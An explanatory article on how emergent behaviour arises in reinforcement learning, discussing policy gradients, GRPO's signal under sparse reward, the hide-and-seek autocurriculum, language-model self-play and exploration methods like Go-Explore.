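# Why tool use and new strategies emerge in reinforcement learning agents, and what determines when

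## Learning signals and the meaning of emergence

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Some programs learn behaviour this way that nobody showed them. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which hiders gained a point while no seeker could see them and lost one when any seeker could. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders had begun dragging boxes together and locking them in place as shelters, although moving a box earned them no points.

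Language models show similar behaviour. In *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), a model rewarded only for correct final answers to mathematics problems learned to write and run Python code in 89% of its solutions, with no examples of tool use to imitate. To explain such cases, we first need to understand how a score alone changes behaviour, and why it often fails to.

### From a score to a change in behaviour

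An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, expressed as probabilities. A hide-and-seek agent receives the positions and velocities of the objects and players in view, and its policy assigns probabilities to moving in some direction, grabbing an object or locking one. A language model is itself the policy. Its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and it assigns probabilities to the possible tokens based on the prompt and the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the current policy. In games, a rollout is usually called an episode, and a hide-and-seek episode lasts 240 time steps.

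The reward is the number that the environment or an automatic checker gives after an action. The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then to the end of the rollout, though many systems multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less. Language models learning mathematics mostly get an outcome reward, which is one score for the final result with no credit for intermediate steps.

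Both the hide-and-seek agents and the mathematics model learn by policy gradient, a rule that makes the actions of better-than-average rollouts more likely. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive a common method for language models from it step by step. Without discounting, the rule is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(R_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

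where

- $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy, and $J(\theta)$ for the average return of a whole rollout under that policy;
- $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that average fastest;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts from the current policy, each with $T$ steps numbered by $t$;
- $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action taken there, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ the probability that the policy gave to it;
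- $R_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, and $b(s_t)$, the baseline, is an estimate of the return to expect from that situation;
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable.

The difference $R_t - b(s_t)$ estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. In practice, the training program samples some rollouts, multiplies each action's direction by its advantage, sums the results and moves the parameters a small step. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise, which is considerable when a single rollout is used to estimate an average over all possible rollouts. It leaves the average direction unchanged because the probabilities of all actions always sum to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

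Under this rule, success gives a policy more information than failure does. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the update for one token of a language model. A positive advantage raises the probability of the chosen token. A negative advantage lowers it and spreads the freed probability over the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, regardless of which token is correct. Failure therefore moves a policy mostly toward other actions it already favors. If the policy almost never takes the useful action, thousands of failures do little to make that action more likely.

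Much therefore depends on the starting policy, the one in place before reinforcement learning begins. A game-playing agent usually starts with a random policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that started from a model pretrained in the ordinary way to predict the next token across a huge body of text. It skipped the customary stage of imitating worked solutions. Even so, it scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, before receiving any reward, so roughly one attempt in six was already right. After training, it scored 77.9%.

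Random agents can also get a usable signal from self-play, in which they train against copies of themselves. An unskilled hider faces an equally unskilled seeker, and since one team's gain is the other's loss, one of them earns points from the first game. Baker and colleagues describe this as a natural curriculum, in which the opponent is always at a suitable level. Pretrained models and self-play agents don't have to find their first success by blind search, as a random agent alone with a hard task does.

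### Sparse, delayed and self-generated

Reward is sparse when it is zero for nearly all rollouts of the current policy. Sparsity in this sense depends on the policy as well as the task, so a model may fail a competition problem almost every time early in training and solve it routinely later. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) instead calls a task sparse if, under every policy, knowing which action the agent took barely improves a forecast of its return. This measure depends only on the task, so it is better for comparing tasks. The policy-relative definition is more useful for following one run through time, because the policy changes during the run.

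Delayed reward is a separate difficulty from sparse reward, though Pignatelli and colleagues say the literature often confounds the two. Hide-and-seek shows the difference. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives any reward, which gives the hiders time to build. After that, reward arrives at every step, so it is not sparse. But a hider who pushes a box into a doorway at step 30 gets no reward for it until step 97 at the earliest, after dozens of other actions.

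Working out which of those actions deserves the credit is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. Outcome reward makes it severe. Mishra and colleagues show that, in the group-based method many language models use, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, because the return from each token is the same final score and the baseline is one number per problem. If an answer is right because of one good step in the middle, the filler at the beginning gets the same reinforcement as that step. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts typical rollout lengths at about 500 tokens for easy mathematics, 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems, and over 100,000 for agents that take dozens of turns with tools. If such an agent fails because of a wrong tool call on turn 3, all the sensible turns after it get the same penalty as the wrong call.

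This works because of averaging. Filler appears in good and bad rollouts alike, so the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely tend to cancel, while a helpful step appears more often in the good ones. The cancelling takes many rollouts of both kinds. Mishra and colleagues also suspect a lasting drawback, that models learn whole successful templates and struggle to recombine the parts. They trained a model of about four billion parameters on school-level word problems and found that each update moved the parameters along only about two independent directions, whether the group had two, four or eight rollouts. This result is consistent with their suspicion but does not settle it, because the experiments did not test recombination.

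Finding a good action is also different from learning it. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a standard toy task in which an agent must pick up a key, carry it to a door and open the door to reach a reward. The agent first succeeds by chance while exploring, and credit assignment then turns that chance success into a habit. The paper calls it a fundamental open question how often the agent must succeed before it can learn, and common algorithms often fail to learn from a few isolated successes. So when a behaviour appears late, there are at least two possible reasons: the agent had not found it before, or it had found it several times without learning to repeat it.

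The policy also partly produces its own learning signal. Supervised training uses a fixed set of examples. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a loop in which the policy generates attempts, a checker scores them, and the update changes the policy, which then generates the next batch. A behaviour that becomes slightly more common therefore supplies more examples of itself, while one that drops out of the policy also drops out of the data, leaving nothing from which to relearn it.

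Value estimates have the same circularity. Many systems, including hide-and-seek, train a second network, the critic, to predict returns and use its predictions as the baseline. But those returns depend on the current policy, which keeps changing, and the critic's input contains no information about the change. Pignatelli and colleagues cite measurements on Atari games in which the estimated difference in value between competing actions fluctuated sharply while the expected return stayed constant. A flat performance curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing is changing inside the agent. In self-play, the opponents also come from the policy, so the same manoeuvre can earn points at one stage of training and lose them at another, and a team's score may fall while its skill improves.

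### When a group of attempts carries no signal

How much sparsity hurts is easy to calculate for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the critic. In the form that the DeepSeek-R1 team used, rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

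$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. If all $G$ rollouts succeed or all fail, no reward differs from the mean, and the method sets every advantage to zero. The problem then adds nothing to the update, although generating the group cost as much as ever.

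Suppose that each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of an informative group is

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

The DeepSeek-R1 team sampled 16 outputs per question. The table gives the result for $G = 16$ and the average number of rollouts needed to see at least one success and one failure, which is $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$.

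| Success rate $p$ | Chance that a group of 16 is informative | Average rollouts until both outcomes occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 3 |

When the success rate $p$ is low, a group of $G$ rollouts has roughly a $G \times p$ chance of being informative, so doubling the success rate roughly doubles the number of informative groups. Luo and colleagues derive a general threshold from the same formula. For 16 rollouts, it implies that a group is more likely than not to be informative once the policy succeeds about 4% of the time. Each DeepSeek-R1-Zero update used 512 rollouts across 32 questions. If every question had a success rate of 0.001, about 60% of the updates would have contained no correct answer. Training makes progress in large part because real training sets mix easy and hard problems, but a model can go a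 long time without any signal on the hard ones, which is one cause of plateaus.

The formula assumes a reward with only two values. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also rewarded for putting its answer in the required format, so 16 wrong answers in a group could still get different scores, and the model would have learned formatting from them but no mathematics.

GRPO gives a rare success a heavy weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a correct rollout's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts in its group. One success among 16 therefore gets a weight of about 3.9, against 1 when half the group succeeds. As a result, the agent learns a lucky discovery faster, along with any irrelevant text around it. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses one of the versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, so the weight of a lone success stays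 just below 1. The paper calls problems with almost no successes the dead zone, and reports that plain GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard problem set even with 16 attempts at each problem.

Engineers can work around the wasted groups, but the methods have drawbacks. *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling new problems until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that this can be very inefficient, since the number of rollouts needed grows in inverse proportion to the success rate, as in the last column of the table. *Agent RL Scaling Law*, which also sampled 16 rollouts per problem, dropped every group in which fewer than 20% or more than 80% were correct. This makes training steadier, but it removes groups with one, two or three successes, so the first correct solutions to a hard problem would have been discarded, whatever new method produced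 them. Code use spread in those runs anyway, presumably because the model learned it from problems of medium difficulty.

### What counts as emergence

A behaviour that an agent acquires during reinforcement learning is emergent if nobody demonstrated it and that training did not directly reward it. It may appear suddenly or gradually. Shelter-building in hide-and-seek is emergent, but staying inside the arena is not, because agents lost ten points for leaving. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growing tendency to stop and re-examine its own work is also emergent. Its use of special tags around its reasoning is not, because the format reward directly encouraged it.

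Suddenness is a poor guide to whether a behavior is emergent. At one point, DeepSeek-R1-Zero abruptly began using the word "wait" more often in its reasoning, which the developers called an "aha moment". Its accuracy and answer length also jumped, at step 8,200 of 10,400, because the developers had just doubled the maximum answer length. The code use in *Agent RL Scaling Law* is emergent in the same sense as the shelters, but the paper's main finding is that it grew along fairly predictable curves.

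The words "in that training" matter for language models, which have read a great deal of code and mathematical argument before reinforcement learning starts. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) would reserve the term more strictly, for cases where the internal structure behind a new capability meets specific conditions. It also points out that claims of emergence are weaker when the training text already contains more knowledge of the world. This is a fair warning against treating every emergent behaviour as an invention. The looser definition avoids that mistake because it describes only what the reinforcement learning stage was given. Whether the behaviour was new to the model has to be settled by evidence.

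*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in a better-known sense, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of the language model GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. Each point on the paper's graphs is a different finished model, so the graphs cannot show when during training a model acquired the ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) is closer to the present subject because it follows language models through training, though outside reinforcement learning. Capabilities arrived abruptly there too, at different times depending on the random initial parameters, so the peculiarities of reward cannot explain every sudden onset.

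Grokking is the other term that needs care, because reinforcement learning papers use it in a different sense from the original. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on part of a table of divisions in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 97. It answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million to do as well on the examples held back. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses the word for runs in which reward stays near zero for a long time and then climbs abruptly to near-perfect accuracy, and Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, describe grokking-type transitions in a similar way. The curves look alike, but an explanation of one may not apply to the other. During the wait, Power's network had already mastered its training problems and had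 yet to generalise, whereas a reinforcement learning agent on a plateau has yet to solve the training problems themselves.

Explaining a case of emergence means explaining why that behaviour appeared rather than another, and why it appeared when it did. There are five candidate explanations, and more than one can be true of the same run.

- Competition: opponents who improve keep setting new problems, and new strategies arise as answers to them.
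- Exploration history: the things an agent happens to try early on, partly by luck, settle what it later has the data to learn.
- Gradient dynamics: updates are weak while successes are rare and strengthen as successes multiply, so steady training can produce a long plateau followed by a rapid rise.
- Knowledge inherited from pretraining: the starting policy already produces the behaviour now and then, and reinforcement learning makes it common.
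- Measurement: the underlying skill improves gradually, and an all-or-nothing score registers the improvement only near the end.

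## Competition as the source of new strategies

Six months before the hide-and-seek study appeared, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argued in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that competing agents give one another new problems, and that new behaviour arises from solving them. They start from what they call the "problem problem". An agent stops learning once it has mastered its environment, so researchers who want more capable agents must keep building environments, which is slow. They illustrate this with a one-player version of Go, in which the player tries to surround as much of a 19-by-19 board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places white stones, the same board and aim produce a game that millions of people have played over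 millennia.

Leibo and colleagues use "challenge" for any change in how well one policy does compared with others. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that the learning agents create for one another, without an engineer choosing the order. When one player changes strategy, the other player's best reply changes too. The second player must then learn to carry out the new reply through elementary actions such as moving and turning, and once it succeeds, the first player has a new problem.

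The paper calls this exploration by exploitation. The agent keeps pursuing reward, while its opponent's changing behaviour puts it in new situations and can push it out of habits it would otherwise be stuck in. The agent therefore doesn't need to try unfamiliar things on purpose.

### Why a counter-strategy has to wait

The argument also explains the order in which strategies appear. Suppose that hiders seal themselves into a shelter in a fraction $q$ of episodes. Fetching a ramp costs a seeker $c$ points on average, because it could have spent the time chasing, and earns $g$ points if there is a sealed shelter to climb into. The average benefit of fetching a ramp is then

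$$qg - c$$

Before shelters exist, $q$ is zero and fetching a ramp only lowers the seekers' expected reward, so policy gradient makes it rarer. Fetching a ramp raises expected reward only when $q$ exceeds $c/g$. Seekers therefore cannot settle on using ramps before hiders settle on building shelters, and hiders have no reason to guard the ramps before seekers use them. This assumes that ramps have no other use. If they also helped seekers cross ordinary walls, ramp use could come first.

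On this view, competition explains both why and when a new behaviour emerges. The behaviour emerges because it beats the opponent's current strategy, and it emerges at that point because the opponent has only just started using that strategy.

### The six stages of hide-and-seek

The best-known evidence that competition produces new strategies is a 2019 study by Baker and colleagues, then at OpenAI. They placed two small teams of agents in a simulated arena with randomly generated walls and rooms, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could lock objects, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. An agent could see other agents and objects only if they were in front of it and nothing blocked its view.

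Teammates share rewards, so when a seeker sees any hider, every hider loses a point for that time step and every seeker gains one. Nobody scores during the preparation phase, which is the first 96 of an episode's 240 steps, so each agent can gain or lose at most 144 points from hiding and seeking.

The agents learned by self-play with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The critic had access to the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agent, but only during training. The researchers ran the experiment with three seeds and identified six stages.

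| Stage | Episodes so far | Since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run | from early in training | – |
| Hiders build shelters | about 25 million | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps | about 100 million | about 75 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps away | about 110 million | about 10 million |
| Seekers surf on boxes | about 380 million | about 270 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes | later still | – |

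In the second stage, hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them, which kept the seekers out. Seekers then learned to drag a ramp to the shelter, run up it and drop in. Hiders responded by using part of the preparation phase to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

The researchers expected the sequence to end at that point, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box to the shelter. This box surfing was possible because the simulator let agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. If an agent held on to the box beneath its feet, the box moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building, so that the seekers had nothing to ride.

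Each counterstrategy in the table appears after the strategy it counters, as it should if the autocurriculum argument is right. Box surfing is especially good evidence because a seeker with an unlocked ramp would gain nothing from it. It became worthwhile only after the hiders had locked the ramps at the edge. The designers had not planned for box surfing, and OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the study that the team did not know its environment supported some of these strategies.

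Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, also reproduced the result outside OpenAI. Their own training system reached the same solution up to five times faster in wall-clock time. The speed-up came from using hardware more efficiently, so it does not show that the agents needed fewer games.

### What changed the timing

In the default setup, training reached the fourth stage, ramp defence, after 132.3 million episodes (nearly 32 billion time steps) and 34 hours. The rounded figures in the table add up to somewhat less. Baker and colleagues then varied the setup, and several changes had large effects even though they did not change the contest itself.

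Batch size, the amount of experience that goes into each update, was one factor. The default was 64,000 short segments of play. Larger batches cut the training time sharply, but the number of episodes needed changed little as long as the batch held at least 32,000 segments. According to the paper, runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged. OpenAI's summary reports only that they did not reach ramp defence within the allotted number of episodes, so they may have been slow rather than stuck. The rules and rewards were the same, but smaller batches give noisier estimates of which actions helped, and that was enough to hold back the sequence of strategies.

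Progress also depended on what information the critic received. When the researchers limited it to what the agent itself could perceive, training stalled at the third stage, ramp use. Hiders still had a strong incentive to deal with the ramps, but the training program was apparently worse at identifying which of their actions had helped.

Randomisation affected which strategies emerged as well as when. The standard game varied the layout and starting positions between episodes. With less variation, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes learned a simpler strategy, such as running away while holding a box as a movable shield. Competition created the need to block the seekers' view, and the range of situations in training helped determine which solution the hiders found, such as a shield or a shelter.

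### Comparison with agents that seek novelty

The main alternative that Baker and colleagues considered was intrinsic motivation, in which an agent earns reward for encountering something new rather than for achieving a goal. In the count-based version, the reward is larger for states the agent has visited less often. When the researchers defined a state only by the positions of the boxes on the floor, the agent moved the boxes a great deal. When they added rotations, velocities and eventually everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, box movement fell sharply. An agent can then collect the reward without touching a box, because a state can be new in so many other ways. Random network distillation, a novelty method designed for such complex inputs, did only slightly better.

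The novelty-seeking agents moved objects around without apparent purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. Baker and colleagues conclude that competition is the more promising way to produce behaviour that people would recognise as useful. The experiment supports the narrower claim that competition directs exploration without anyone having to specify which features of the world matter. The novelty-seeking agents had nobody to hide from, so their failure to build shelters does not show that they explored badly.

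The researchers also tested whether the agents had learned anything reusable. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks and compared them with count-based agents and agents starting from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a required order, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the count-based agents on a task that required remembering and counting objects.

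On the fifth task, building a shelter around an object, they learned more slowly than agents trained from scratch and reached the same final score, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to adapt easily. Through the autocurriculum, the agents had mostly learned a sequence of responses to particular opponents, not a general ability to build.

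### Where competition falls short

The autocurriculum argument predicts when a counter-strategy becomes useful, but not how long agents take to find it. Once hiders were building shelters, seekers had an incentive to get in, yet they needed another 75 million episodes to learn to use ramps. Hiders then took only 10 million episodes to learn to counter the ramps.

This is probably because the hiders already knew how to drag and lock objects and only had to do the same with ramps. The seekers had to drag a ramp to the right place, line it up, climb it and drop into the shelter, and they gained nothing until the whole sequence worked. Baker and colleagues describe tool use as a difficult exploration problem. The earlier stages may even have made ramp use harder to learn, because fetching ramps wasted time before shelters existed and training would have suppressed it.

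Later experiments separated the effect of competition from the effect of how agents search for strategies. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a smaller version of hide-and-seek with two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a single room with a door. It kept self-play and changed only where episodes began. The program stored situations that the agents had already reached and started 70% of episodes from one of them. It favoured situations where the critic's value estimates were changing quickly or the two sides' estimates disagreed, since either suggests that the agents still have something to learn. While seekers were learning about ramps, for example, many episodes started with the seeker close to the wall.

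The same four stages, ending with ramp defence, appeared with half as many samples as ordinary self-play needed. The opponents were still learning from one another, so the reduction came from putting the agents in useful situations more often. *AutoDIME* (2022) had earlier used a teacher, a second learning program, to choose the starting conditions in a similar game. All four stages appeared there too, and the amount of ramp use depended on what the teacher was rewarded for.

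The rewards in Chen and colleagues' game also suggest that competition can create a fairly weak incentive. Hiders averaged about −20 points per episode when they could only run, and about 30 once they could block the door. When seekers learned to use the ramp, the hiders' average fell only to about 25, then rose to about 40 as hiders learned to defend the ramp. Averaged over all games, the ramp therefore gained seekers about five points per episode before the hiders adapted. If the original game was similar, its seekers had to find a long and exact sequence of actions for a modest average reward.

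*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) describes an even simpler test with no arms race, in which a single seeker had to use a ramp to reach a hider that never moved. After 25 million time steps, well under a million episodes, five training methods given the same problem and reward had success rates ranging from 6.4% to 99.7%. An agent can therefore learn to use a ramp without an adapting opponent, provided that something has already created the need for the ramp.

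The agents in *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) started with far more knowledge because they were copies of GPT-6 Astra, a pretrained model from OpenAI. They played a version of the game with one hider and one seeker, saw the arena through generated first-person images, and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviewed what had happened and added written lessons to a playbook for the next round. The experiment used no reinforcement learning. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (within 50 games).

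Shelters again came before ramps, but after dozens of games instead of tens of millions. Chi and colleagues warn against using these numbers to compare efficiency, because their agents started with knowledge of what walls and ramps are for, whereas the 2019 agents started from random behaviour. They also report only one run, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of the original study, which could explain both the order and the speed. Even so, the result fits the other experiments. New strategies emerge from competition sooner when agents start with the relevant knowledge, so a long wait is not inherent to competition.

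Competition also does not guarantee that new strategies keep coming. Baker and colleagues call the set of strategies in their game inherently bounded and doubt that agents would go beyond the six stages without changes to the environment. A single unbeatable move can end the sequence much earlier. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the first versions of the arena had no outer edge, so hiders could run away forever and had no reason to build. The researchers had to add a penalty for leaving the arena. The autocurriculum therefore depended partly on designers noticing when the agents no longer needed new strategies.

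Leibo and colleagues describe another way progress can stop. In rock-paper-scissors, players can keep changing strategy to beat each other, but they cycle through the same strategies and never meet a new problem. Forgetting can have the same effect in richer games. If an agent loses the ability to beat an old strategy, that strategy can return, and both sides relearn what they once knew. Successful self-play systems usually guard against this by training against a varied collection of past opponents as well as the latest one. In games with as many possible strategies as chess or Go, self-play seems able to keep producing new ones. For example, the chess openings that the program AlphaZero played most often changed during training.

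None of the hide-and-seek experiments compares the same task with and without a rival. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) comes closer to this comparison, using simulated drones. Drones that trained against competitors, with a sparse reward for winning, won 91.17% of their head-to-head races on average. A control group that trained alone with the same kind of sparse reward often lost even to drones that trained alone with a dense reward, which is given continually for good flying. The difference was clearest on tracks with obstacles.

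This is good evidence that rivals can make a sparse reward usable. But head-to-head racing favours drones that had met opponents before, so the win rate overstates how much better they flew. Adding competition to the dense reward didn't help and often led to more defeats, possibly because the two sets of rewards conflicted. Competition worked by changing what the agent could learn from, and whether it helped depended on the rest of the reward.

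Some emergent behaviour appears without an opponent. The model in *Agent RL Scaling Law* learned to write code while training on a fixed set of mathematics problems, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to re-examine its own answers under similar conditions. The problems did not get harder in response to either model, so competition can't be the cause, and at least one of the other explanations must account for these behaviours.

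### Self-play in language models

Researchers have also tried giving language models opponents. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models by self-play on two-player text games. According to *Stratagem* (2026), the method uses one model for both players and tells it at each turn which role it has. The players are rewarded only at the end of the game, when the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0. Because one role may be easier than the other, the training program keeps a separate baseline for each role in each game. A win from the weaker position therefore counts for more, and the model gets no credit for the advantage of moving first.

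*SPIRAL* reports that the resulting gains in reasoning carried over beyond the games in several kinds of model. Hide-and-seek training transferred much less well. One possible reason is that a pretrained model already has general ways of reasoning that the games can strengthen, whereas the hide-and-seek agents learned all their skills in a single game.

In other systems, the opponent sets questions for the learner instead of playing against it. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model acts as both a challenger, which writes instructions, and a solver, which answers them, and each update combines the learning signals from both roles. This is meant to address a new form of the "problem problem", in which the supply and difficulty of human-written questions limit what a model can learn. A challenger that improves along with the solver could in principle keep the questions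 hard enough indefinitely.

In practice, these systems often run out of new challenges. *R-Diverse* (2026) reviews several of them and finds that training often becomes unsustainable and may collapse after early gains. It attributes part of the problem to questions that only look varied. A system may avoid repetition within a batch but return to the same kinds of question in later rounds, or it may change the wording while testing the same underlying skill. This closely resembles the circling that Leibo and colleagues warned about. *Search Self-play* (2025) identifies a different limit, that a challenger can draw only on information already in the model. Its own challenger uses outside documents to write questions and check the answers, which adds information that self-play alone could not supply.

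It is harder to judge whether self-play gives language models new strategies, because most of the evidence consists of scores. A higher score may mean that the model has found a new method, or that it uses an old one more reliably. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tried to distinguish the two for the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a model that learns by solving problems it sets itself. The study measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts solves a problem, on programming and competition mathematics.

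The self-play model did better than the pretrained model it started from when both had few attempts. With many attempts, the pretrained model did better, though the difference was not statistically significant. This pattern is what we would expect if self-play mainly made existing solutions more frequent. The paper makes the stronger claim that self-play cannot reach solutions the original model would almost never produce. There is no sign yet that this system has found an equivalent of box surfing, which was absent at the start and became worth finding because of what an opponent had learned to do.

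## Exploration history as the deciding factor

Competition can make a new strategy useful, but an agent can reinforce only behaviour it has tried. In hide-and-seek, the seekers had a reason to use ramps about 75 million episodes before they began using them regularly. According to the exploration-history explanation, such a delay is mostly the time agents take to reach their first useful successes. Each success changes what an agent tries next, so early discoveries make some later ones easier and others much harder. On this view, which behaviour emerges depends largely on which one the agent finds first.

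### Waiting for the first success

A test called Deep Sea, from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), shows how long an agent can take to discover a rewarding strategy. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid. At each step it drops one row and moves left or right. It receives a reward of 1 if it moves right at every step, but each move right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, which adds up to 0.01 over a perfect episode. The action that moves the agent right differs from square to square, so it can't succeed by repeating one action.

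An agent that makes all $N$ choices at random succeeds with probability $2^{-N}$, so it needs $2^N$ attempts on average, which is 1,024 for $N = 10$ and 1,048,576 for $N = 20$. Adding ten choices multiplies the average number of attempts by about a thousand, even though each choice is no harder than before.

The wait also varies widely. The chance of having no success after $n$ attempts is $(1 - 2^{-N})^n$. For $N = 20$, one random agent in twenty succeeds within about 54,000 attempts, and one in twenty needs more than 3.1 million. Two runs that differ only in their seed could therefore make the same discovery at very different times, even though the agents are equally capable.

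Learning can make the wait even longer. An agent that has never reached the prize has only seen moving right reduce its reward, so training teaches it to move left. If it now moves right only 5% of the time, its chance of success with $N = 10$ is $0.05^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 trillion, roughly the same as a random agent's with $N = 43$. Something similar happened in the Atari game Pitfall, which has 32 positive rewards scattered over 255 rooms and small penalties for many actions. According to *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), standard agents learned to stand still or pace back and forth near the start.

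The $2^N$ figure applies to random search, so a better exploration method can beat it. Osband and colleagues tested three learning methods on grids of up to 50 rows. A policy gradient method and a standard method that learns the value of each action both scored poorly. Bootstrapped DQN did well on the larger grids. It keeps several value estimates and follows one of them for a whole episode, so it can try an untested strategy for many steps in a row.

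In *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, Adamczyk (2025) found that an untrained network tends to choose similar actions in similar situations, rather than choosing at random each time. In a simple simulation, such networks moved in nearly straight lines and often failed to get through a narrow gap. The initial parameters therefore affect which experiences an agent can learn from, even before it receives its first reward.

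### Why stepping stones matter

Suppose that the 20-choice task gives a reward halfway, and that the agent keeps the first ten choices once it has found them. It then needs about 1,024 attempts for each half, or 2,048 in total, instead of over a million. With $k$ equal stages the expected cost is

$$k \times 2^{N/k}$$

so four stages of five choices would need only about 128 attempts. The saving is so large because the agent no longer has to get everything right in a single attempt. This is the reasoning behind partial-credit rewards, which engineers add to shorten the wait. A stepping stone can also arise without anyone planning it, when a skill learned for one purpose is part of another, as locking boxes was for the hiders who went on to lock ramps.

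The calculation assumes that the agent can reliably return to the halfway point. If it repeats each of the first ten choices only 90% of the time, it reaches the halfway point in about 35% of attempts, and the second half takes about 2,900 attempts instead of 1,024. The randomness that the agent needs to explore the second half also makes it stray on the way there, a problem Ecoffet and colleagues call derailment.

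A problem called detachment can affect agents that earn a bonus for visiting new places. For example, an agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the west maze, then wander into the east maze by chance and finish exploring it. By then it has forgotten how to get back to where it left off in the west. It has also used up the novelty bonuses along the way, so it has no incentive to return.

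Their algorithm, Go-Explore, deals with both problems by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the game to that point, and takes random actions. If these lead somewhere new, it archives the new situation and the route to it. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats matching images as the same situation. A second phase trains an ordinary policy to reproduce the best routes even when the game includes random disturbances.

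The best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires hundreds of precise actions between rewards. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), the later version of the work, reports an average score of 43,791, compared with a previous best of 11,618 and a human average of 4,753. When the archive also recorded the character's position, room, level and keys, the average rose to about 1.7 million.

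The result was even clearer for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with no reward for partial progress. PPO, the method used in hide-and-seek, found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a novelty bonus and the same information as Go-Explore also found none, even with 50 times as much training as Go-Explore used to explore. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained on those routes succeeded in 99% of trials.

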